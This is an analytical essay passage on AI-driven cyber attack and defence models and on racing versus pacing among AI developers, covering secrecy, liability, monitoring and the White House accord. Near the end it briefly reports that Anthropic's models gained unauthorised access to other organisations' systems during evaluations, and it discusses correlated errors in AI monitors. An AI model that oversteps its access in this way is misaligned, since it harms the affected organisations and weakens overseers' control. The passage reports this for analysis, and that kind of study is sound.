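In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) ask whether defenders can keep up when attackers are improving too. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System, but the monograph gives only their own views. They worry mainly about irreversible harm, such as the corruption of a bank's settlement records.

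In their model, a is the attackers' capability and P is the amount of prevention that defenders have built up by removing or strengthening weak points:

- change in a over time = a(μe^(−θP) − δ)
- change in P over time = π − ξa
- risk of irreversible harm = Λ₀ae^(−θP)

Without prevention, attacker capability grows at a rate μ and becomes outdated at a rate δ. The strength of prevention is θ. Defenders add prevention at a rate π, and each unit of attacker capability undoes it at a rate ξ by opening new weak points. Λ₀ sets the overall level of risk.

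The two sides balance when a = π/ξ and P = ln(μ/δ)/θ, but this balance is unstable. With Nagaraj and Lee's illustrative values (μ = 0.5, δ = 0.1, θ = 1, π = 0.3, ξ = 0.5), it lies at a = 0.6 and P = 1.61. The equations then give how much prevention defenders need at the start to keep up in the long run.

| Attackers' capability at the start | Prevention needed at the start |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | None |
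| 0.3 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 1.61 |
| 1.2 | 3.36 |

If defenders start with more prevention than this, the risk falls towards zero. If they start with less, attackers eventually undo prevention faster than defenders can add it, and the risk grows without limit. Waiting puts defenders at a disadvantage, because they need more than twice as much prevention when the attackers' capability doubles from 0.6 to 1.2. Working faster helps them, since doubling π moves the point of balance from a = 0.6 to a = 1.2.

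Nagaraj and Lee compare detecting attacks, which requires keeping pace with attackers' capability, with preventing them by completely removing a dangerous option, such as an AI agent's authority to make certain payments. If attackers' capability grows at a rate g and defenders discount future spending at a rate r, the total cost of detection is proportional to 1/(r − g). In their example, r is 0.1, and detection costs 5 if attackers do not improve and 50 if g is 0.09. Prevention costs 2 in both cases. They conclude that only prevention reduces the risk of irreversible harm, and that the case for it gets stronger as attackers improve faster.

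The first half of that conclusion is largely an assumption. Nagaraj and Lee leave detection out of the formula for risk because they assume that no monitor can react in time, but the bank's intercepted transfer shows that monitors sometimes can.

The second half holds most clearly for options that defenders can remove completely. If stronger attackers keep opening new weak points, gradual prevention becomes very expensive, and its cost relative to detection approaches a constant instead of zero. In the model, defenders add prevention at the same rate however badly they are doing, but real defenders would probably spend more after a disaster. Nagaraj and Lee call the speed at which attackers are improving the main unknown, and they have no estimate of it. The model is therefore more useful for deciding what to measure than for predicting who will win.

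### Cheaper attacks

Anthropic says models like Mythos Preview greatly reduce the time and money needed to find and exploit security flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks.

Lower costs can increase the number of attacks even if the methods stay the same. Suppose an attack succeeds once in 100 tries and a success is worth $5,000, so each try is worth $50 on average. If a try costs $200, the attack loses money, but if it costs $20, the attack is profitable. Attackers can then profit from targeting victims who were previously not worth the expense. If basic precautions reduce the success rate to one in 1,000, each try is worth only $5, and the attack loses money even at $20 a try.

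In October 2026, Anthropic argued that standard defences against cyberattacks are no longer enough. In May, it had recommended basic precautions such as multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password, because they help even when a patch arrives late. These positions are compatible because basic precautions can make many cheap attacks unprofitable, but are less likely to stop an attacker who has a valuable target and a model that finds new flaws. Similarly, in Nagaraj and Lee's model, defenders keep up much more easily if stronger attackers only use existing weak points than if they keep opening new ones.

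### Could costs produce a stalemate?

In the equations for a and P, the attackers' capability can grow by a constant percentage for ever, with no increasing penalty to stop it. This resembles the cheetah and impala model before it included a penalty for speed, so it is not surprising that the contest can escalate without limit.

Nagaraj and Lee also consider an attacker whose costs rise with the square of its capability u. With their illustrative values, the attacker's net gain is

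20ue^(−P) − 2.5u²

The attacker does best with a capability of u = 4e^(−P), where P is the amount of prevention. This is 4 without any prevention and about 1.5 with one unit. That unit reduces the harm by 86%, because attacks succeed less often and the attacker also invests less. At the price of prevention in the example, the defender does best at P = 2.54, and the attacker then chooses a capability of about 0.32. Neither side gains by escalating further, so this is a stalemate.

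Now suppose AI halves the attacker's costs. The defender's best response is to raise P to 2.88, and the attacker's capability rises to about 0.45. The harm stays the same, but the defender spends 14% more. This resembles the Red Queen, and it suggests that cheaper attacks can make a stalemate more expensive to maintain without necessarily ending it.

Such a stalemate would be less stable in practice, because attackers have different aims. A criminal gives up when attacks stop paying, but a hostile state may accept a financial loss in order to do damage. Attackers can also change targets. In another of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, stronger detection in one area raises the share of effort spent on undetectable attacks from 14% to nearly 100%. But the attacker's total effort is fixed in that example, so the attacker cannot give up.

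Attacks might also become milder, since an intruder who steals a little at a time may go unnoticed for longer. The myxoma virus suggests that this restraint could easily break down. Parasites can evolve to be deadlier when hosts recover faster, and by the same reasoning, an intruder who expects to be discovered soon should take everything at once. Attackers who want to cause damage have no reason to hold back.

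### Shared software and lost diversity

Computers that run the same software have the same flaws, so an attack that works on one can work on millions. Such computers lack the protection that bacteria get from varied CRISPR defences.

Sharing also attracts attackers. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, the reward for attacking a shared AI model grows with the number of institutions that use it, while the cost stays the same. In one example, profit-seeking attackers prefer the shared model to separate targets once it has about 36 users, and attackers who mainly want to do harm prefer it from about five. In another, the chance of an attack is 5% with 100 users and 50% with 1,000, so each new user raises the risk for the others.

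In nature, attacks on common types help preserve variety. Unusual software may also escape some attacks, but its users lose compatibility and support, and that loss probably matters more to most of them.

The same problem affects AI systems that watch for attacks. If monitors make independent errors, averaging ten monitors' results reduces the error variance to 10% of a single monitor's. But if their errors have a correlation of 0.2, as they might when all the monitors use the same model, averaging ten reduces it only to 28%, and even averaging a thousand cannot reduce it below 20%.

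Dividing a network into isolated parts can make up for some of the lost diversity. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, an attack that would have reached 80% of a network reached only 20% when they divided it into four parts. But an attacker who gets into all four can still reach 80%, so dividing the network helps little if the same credentials work in every part. Firms also tend to underinvest in prevention, because much of the benefit goes to others. In a simulated network of 200 firms, requiring each firm to do what was best for the whole group reduced the expected harm by 39%.

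Shared software gives defenders one large advantage that bacteria lack. A bacterium passes its CRISPR defences mainly to its descendants, but a single patch or component proved correct can protect every user who installs it. Sharing therefore makes most sense for components that people can specify precisely and prove correct. Diversity is more valuable where they can't, as with AI agents and the systems that monitor them.

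### Why neither side is likely to die out

Attackers, like phages, have a threshold success rate below which they cannot keep going. If a successful attack earns $5,000, an attacker who spends $200 on each attempt needs one success in 25 to break even, while one who spends $20 needs only one in 250. Cheaper attacks therefore make attackers harder to eliminate, even if defences improve a great deal.

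Below that threshold, people who attack for profit would stop, but they would not disappear as a phage does. They can live on other income and return when conditions improve, and their methods survive as files that cost almost nothing to keep. Computers that nobody updates are also a reservoir where old methods still work. A particular method can disappear if software is proven immune to it and every user installs the proven version, but that would not eliminate attackers.

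Defenders are also likely to persist. Some firms can fail after an attack, but their customers still need banks and hospitals, and other organisations can take over the work. Thieves depend on working computers and solvent victims, so their income falls if they do too much damage, much as predators starve when prey become scarce. This protection is weakest against attackers who want destruction for its own sake, particularly if most of their victims use the same software and could fail at the same time.

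## Competition among AI developers

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the other companies that build the most capable AI models resemble trees in a forest. They all try to make their models more capable, and what each gains depends on how its models compare with its rivals'. In nature, such races slow down when competitors reach a limit on the resources they can use, when some drop out, or when they diverge, but companies can also agree to slow down.

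In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for *pacing*, in which each developer deliberately slows its AI development on condition that the others do the same. The leaders of several rival companies soon voiced support, according to *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026). More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed a letter urging the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing.

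### Spending and its limits

In the contest model of rival stags, the stags together never put more into the contest than the prize is worth. That limit is less firm for AI developers, because nobody knows what the prize is worth and because investors fund companies based on what they expect them to earn years later, whereas a stag can grow antlers only from food it has already eaten.

Investors have so far kept raising the limit. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. In late September, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. In the contest model, spending would halve if investors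 came to think the prize was worth half as much, although agreements already signed would delay the fall.

Money cannot immediately buy chips that nobody has made, and a company cannot build a data centre where local opposition prevents it.

Such limits can slow every developer, but they don't remove the reason to race, since the companies then compete for chips and building sites as well. Progress may also slow less than the supply of chips. In the economist Gan's model (*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, 2026), a lab with a quarter of the computing power for research still works half as fast.

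*Who Can Say No?* argues that companies can't slow down because investors have already put in money expecting fast progress. This is only partly convincing. A company that slows its research on new capabilities can use the same data centres to serve customers or study safety. Its investors would lose most if customers left for a rival with better models, so rivalry is still the main obstacle to slowing down.

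### Fewer rivals or different markets

Mergers have not visibly eased the competition. Elon Musk's xAI is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX. The merger gave xAI a larger owner but did not remove a competitor. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic are also still competing.

Fewer developers would not necessarily compete less intensely either. In the contest model, when there are fewer rivals, their total spending is a smaller share of the prize, but each rival spends more. Gan's model gives a clearer reason to prefer fewer developers. When a lab speeds up, it adds to a risk that all the labs share, but it considers only its own share of that risk. That share is a third with three labs and a sixth with six, so each lab races harder as the field grows.

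Companies could reduce the pressure by settling into different markets, as competing finches can come to eat different seeds. General-purpose AI makes this hard because the same model can write software, answer customers' questions and plan a holiday, so improving it for one market often improves it for the others. Basu describes OpenAI launching a wide range of products in September 2026, including a personal assistant, which looks more like expansion than specialisation. Developers may still end up with different customers, but they would still need better models, much as trees of different species all need light.

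### When two rivals can pace

Fudenberg and Koh ask when two companies that care only about profit would hold back without government intervention. In their model, each company chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, and its capability is the sum of its progress so far. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a fixed speed g, also between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only while the more capable company's capability exceeds this safety knowledge, but it can then strike at any time and would permanently end both companies' profits.

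Until then, a company with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profits at the rate

e^(αA − βB)

Here α measures how much a company's own progress raises its profits, and β measures how much its rival's progress lowers them. Because α is larger than β, both companies earn more when they advance together. Development costs nothing in the model, so spending limits cannot end this race.

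Suppose that both companies start level with safety, and that the risk of disaster is a constant λ per year whenever either one is ahead of it. (The full model also lets the risk rise with the distance.) If both pace at speed g, their profits grow at a rate of g(α − β) with no risk. If both race at speed 1, their profits grow at α − β, but a disaster may end them. Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to growth and λ to risk. Fudenberg and Koh find three cases:

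- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither company gains by changing its strategy alone, and permanent pacing is not.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not.

The upper limit comes from the case of a leader whose rival will race whatever happens. If the leader slows to speed g, the most advanced AI stays safe until the rival catches up. But the leader gives up (1 − g)α of growth, and its lead shrinks because the rival doesn't slow down. The leader therefore slows down only if the risk is high.

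With invented values of α = 0.6, β = 0.4 and g = 0.5, racing together adds 10 percentage points to annual growth. Pacing is then possible if the annual risk is at least 10%, but only a risk above 30% rules out permanent racing. Between those levels, the outcome depends on what each company expects of the other. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's own examples, a leader that slows down while its rival races on is only about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced. That loss is enough to make it race, even though both companies would earn more if both paced.

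Under the pacing strategy, a company that is behind races until it catches up, and the leader waits for it if safety research is not too far behind. Once they are level, both advance only as fast as safety research does. A simpler threat can also work, in which both companies pace themselves until one breaks the pattern, and then both race forever. Pacing is easier to sustain when safety research is faster, the companies are more patient, or the risk of disaster is higher.

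If the companies diverged and sold to different customers, a rival's progress would do less harm, so β would fall. With β at 0.25 instead of 0.4, pacing requires a risk of at least 17.5% a year instead of 10%, because the companies gain more by racing ahead together. Divergence reduces effort in the contest model, but this model doesn't subtract effort from the companies' gains. Separate markets might therefore reduce wasteful spending but make it harder to agree on a safe speed.

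### Why secrecy makes cheating more attractive

Developers use new models internally before they release them, so rivals learn of an advance late. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag L between when a company develops a capability and when it deploys it. The capability becomes visible, earns money and creates risk only once it is deployed.

A company that secretly races while its rival paces builds a lead of (1 − g)L before the rival can notice. The rival can then race too, but it cannot go faster than the cheater, so the lead never shrinks. With the values above and a lag L of one year, the lead is half a unit of capability, and the cheater's profits are about 22% higher than in a level race.

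With a constant risk, their formula for the value of cheating becomes

(1 − e^(−kL)) / k + e^(−kL) / (k + β(1 − g)), where k = r − α + βg + λ

The first part is what the cheater earns while its rival still paces, and the second is what it earns once both race. The rate at which companies discount future profits is r. Below the upper limit on λ, pacing can hold only if this total does not exceed the value of pacing, 1/(r − g(α − β)). The table uses r = 0.4 and gives values in years of current profit.

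| Risk of disaster per year (λ) | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Longest lag at which pacing can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.0 | 3.3 | Pacing cannot hold |
| 0.12 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 4 months |
| 0.15 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 11 months |
| 0.20 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 24 months |
| 0.35 | 1.8 | 3.3 | Any lag |

Secrecy matters most when pacing is only slightly better than racing. Companies could shorten the lag by letting outsiders report on their internal models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest evaluators such as METR, which assesses AI risks. But mutual racing remains an equilibrium however short the lag is, so openness makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it.

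The model has only two companies, and both know exactly how dangerous AI is and how far safety research has progressed, which real developers don't. If developers believed the risk was 5% a year when it was really 35%, they would race and average 1.8 years of profit instead of 3.3.

### Which conduct spreads

Companies may copy whoever is doing well rather than calculate equilibria. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models this with developers that compete in pairs over many rounds for a large final prize. Some always take safety precautions, some never do, and some start safely and then copy their rival's last move. Precautions have a cost, and developers that skip them work s times as fast. But a developer that always skips them has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out its gains.

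Suppose that the prize is close and far larger than anything the developers earn along the way. Two safe developers finish together and get half each. Two unsafe ones also share the prize, and get it s times as quickly, but each may lose everything. Developers as a group therefore do better with safe conduct when

p > 1 − 1/s

Safe conduct spreads only under a stricter condition. An unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe rival and half of it from another unsafe one. A safe developer gets half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. If each kind meets both kinds equally often, the unsafe developer wins three times as much, and wins it s times as fast. Safe conduct spreads when

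p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If skipping precautions makes a developer 50% faster, the results are as follows.

| Chance of disaster for an unsafe developer | Better for developers as a group | Conduct that spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

Han and colleagues call the middle range the dilemma zone because unsafe conduct spreads there, even though developers as a group do better with safe conduct. Regulation would help in this zone, which runs from 50% to 83% if skipping precautions doubles a developer's speed. In the lowest range, they argue, forcing developers to be safe would only delay the benefits. That conclusion depends on defining welfare as the average payoff to developers, which leaves out harm to everyone else.

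The results change when the prize is far away. Developers then care more about what they earn in each round, and safe conduct usually wins if unsafe developers face a high enough risk of disaster or of getting caught. Developers who copy their rival's last move also do well in a long race, because they have time to respond. Predicting how AI developers will behave therefore requires knowing how close they think they are to a decisive lead.

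People in one experiment responded more to their rivals than to the danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play a two-player race of at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and earned more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

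Participants chose the unsafe option about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. But other things being equal, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe reply by more than 80%. Players who were behind also took more risks, though that effect was weaker. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, and the participants were not running companies. Still, the result suggests that warnings about danger may do less to slow a race than seeing a rival slow down.

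### Liability and a shared disaster

If one company's AI could destroy every company, rivals have a common interest in safety. But each company still has two reasons to race: it considers only its own losses, and it gains customers by reaching the market first. Gan's model separates these two causes.

In a model, three labs move from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, the transition takes 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If they follow a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, it takes 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%.

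The figures of 18 months and 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at that speed. The model therefore shows only what would follow if labs raced this fast, not whether they will. The common rule would also be close to a pause, because by Gan's formula, labs that took 69 months would be putting less than 0.1% of their computing power into capability research.

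Ending the contest for customers would remove more than 90% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. The shared risk also matters, because it and the contest strengthen each other. Gan's figures imply that if the contest continued but each lab had to take the whole risk into account, at least 60% of the difference would disappear. In a version with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, that share is about 80%.

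In principle, liability law could lead a company to take that whole risk into account by making it pay for the harm it does to others. This should work best for accidents whose damages the company can afford. After a catastrophe, the company might be bankrupt, or there might be no court left to hear the case. Compulsory insurance could help up to the largest loss that insurers could cover, because an insurer would charge a reckless company more before anything went wrong.

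Gan also finds that both causes would disappear if every lab published its discoveries immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each would bear the full effect of its own research because that research would advance everyone. Labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and keep some work private, and if rivals can copy a discovery only after a delay, the reward for making it first can still be enough to keep labs racing.

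### American and Chinese developers

Separation protected Huffaker's mites because populations on different oranges collapsed at different times. It offers less protection in AI competition because a disaster that began with an American company's AI could reach China, and ideas also spread between the two countries.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through *diffusion*, or learning from the leader. Diffusion closes about 11% of the remaining gap each month. One way it can happen is through open-weight models, which anyone can download and study.

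At first, diffusion provides 81% of the follower's progress, but it works only while the follower still has something to learn from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower therefore needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. This gives a leading country some room to pause, though not much. The six months and the 12 months are again judgements from the AI Futures Project, and Gan inferred the 81% from them.

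Under this model, restrictions on chip exports reduce the follower's own research, which is the smaller part of its progress at the start, but do little to stop it learning from published work. Chips still matter a great deal over a longer period, since a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12.

In Gan's example, some domestic rules that reduce the leader's own risk increase the risk for the world as a whole. They slow the leader late in development, which lets a racing follower catch up when AI is already very capable.

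### Promises, competition law and the White House accord

Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is to keep a promise of restraint that rivals do not share. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped that commitment. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive similarly said that unilateral commitments made little sense if "competitors are blazing ahead".

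The models support part of this argument. In Gan's study of competing labs, when one lab slows down, the others slow down by less, so its restraint achieves much less than a common rule would. A careful company among reckless ones is much like a prudent phage in a shared well. But critics also have a point. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises by AI companies worthless. A company whose rivals don't believe its promises will also find it harder to reach a conditional agreement.

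A joint slowdown, unlike a unilateral one, could break competition law. The law restricts agreements between competitors because customers usually lose when rivals promise not to improve their products. But the legal risk of a joint slowdown may also discourage the conversations developers need to coordinate one. A government could remove that obstacle by permitting narrow agreements on safety or by setting the limits itself.

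On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legal requirements, although President Trump called it morally binding.

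The companies later agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a first review by its board committee. The listed dates include no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

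Such controls could prevent some accidents, but the accord does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before by speeding up. In the model, even requiring every lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%.

Under the accord, the auditors assess whether a company's controls work, and the board committee receives their reports. Pacing would also require rivals, or a body they all trust, to learn how capable each company's unreleased models are. Audits that gave them this information might have shortened the lag that makes secret racing attractive.

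### How dangerous is the race?

People who think the danger of racing is exaggerated can draw on the same models. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, the labs in Gan's model would develop AI at least as fast as assumed even without a contest, because they want their profits sooner. Rivalry would then not be the main reason for their speed. Gan also leaves out what customers lose when useful products arrive later. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies from new ones.

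Companies have their own reasons to be careful, since customers may avoid products they don't trust. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the signing of the accord, "Safety is how trust is earned." The need for trust gives developers a stronger reason to prevent failures that customers notice than to prevent a rare disaster that no customer has experienced.

AI companies could cause a disaster without being reckless or malicious. In the example with a risk of 5% a year, racing is better for both companies than pacing. Yet if that risk continued for ten years, the chance of disaster would reach 39%. The companies accept this risk because the model counts only their profits. The result resembles evolutionary suicide, except that a catastrophe could also kill people who own no shares in the companies and took no part in the race.

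Developers acknowledge some of this. Basu reports that Anthropic warned prospective investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while setting out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. Mascellino describes four smaller failures, in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during evaluations. These incidents show that developers do not fully control their models, but they are little help in estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

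The disagreement is therefore mostly about how large the risk is and how quickly safety research can reduce it. These models take both as assumptions, so they can't be used to estimate either. They do show that companies may behave unsafely even when the risk is low, and that a high risk restrains companies only if they believe it is high.

### What agreements can add

Natural selection responds only to births and deaths that have already happened, so it cannot make stags grow smaller antlers to reduce the risk that their descendants die out. Animals sometimes withdraw from a fight, but stags cannot agree to limit the size of their antlers. People can act on forecasts, and rivals can promise to hold back if others do, check whether they have, and appoint someone to punish cheaters.

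Enemies have made such agreements before. *Who Can Say No?* points out that American and Soviet inspectors gained access to the other side's missile sites in 1987. Gan's study of international agreements gives another example, the Montreal Protocol, under which nearly every country phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In both cases, the parties could check whether others were complying.

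An agreement to pause AI development can also weaken over time, even if everyone obeys it, because chips continue to accumulate. The later a country decides to cheat, the faster it could advance. In Gan's example, the follower needs 12 months to catch up when the pause begins but only 5.7 months after two years, so the leader has less time to discover the cheating and respond. More monitoring can make up for this until it costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the countries.

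| Conditions in Gan's example | How long both countries can support a pause |
|---|---|
| Basic case | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Basic case, but monitoring at half the cost | 31.8 months |
| Basic case, but monitoring at twice the cost | Not at all |

The AI Futures Project's proposal, Plan A, would have the United States and China pause for five years, from 2035 to 2040. That is almost twice as long as the longest pause in Gan's example. The dates depend on assumed costs and benefits, so they are not forecasts, but they illustrate a problem caused by growing computing power. To keep a long pause stable, the two countries would have to make monitoring steadily cheaper, respond faster to cheating, or limit the number of chips as well as their use.
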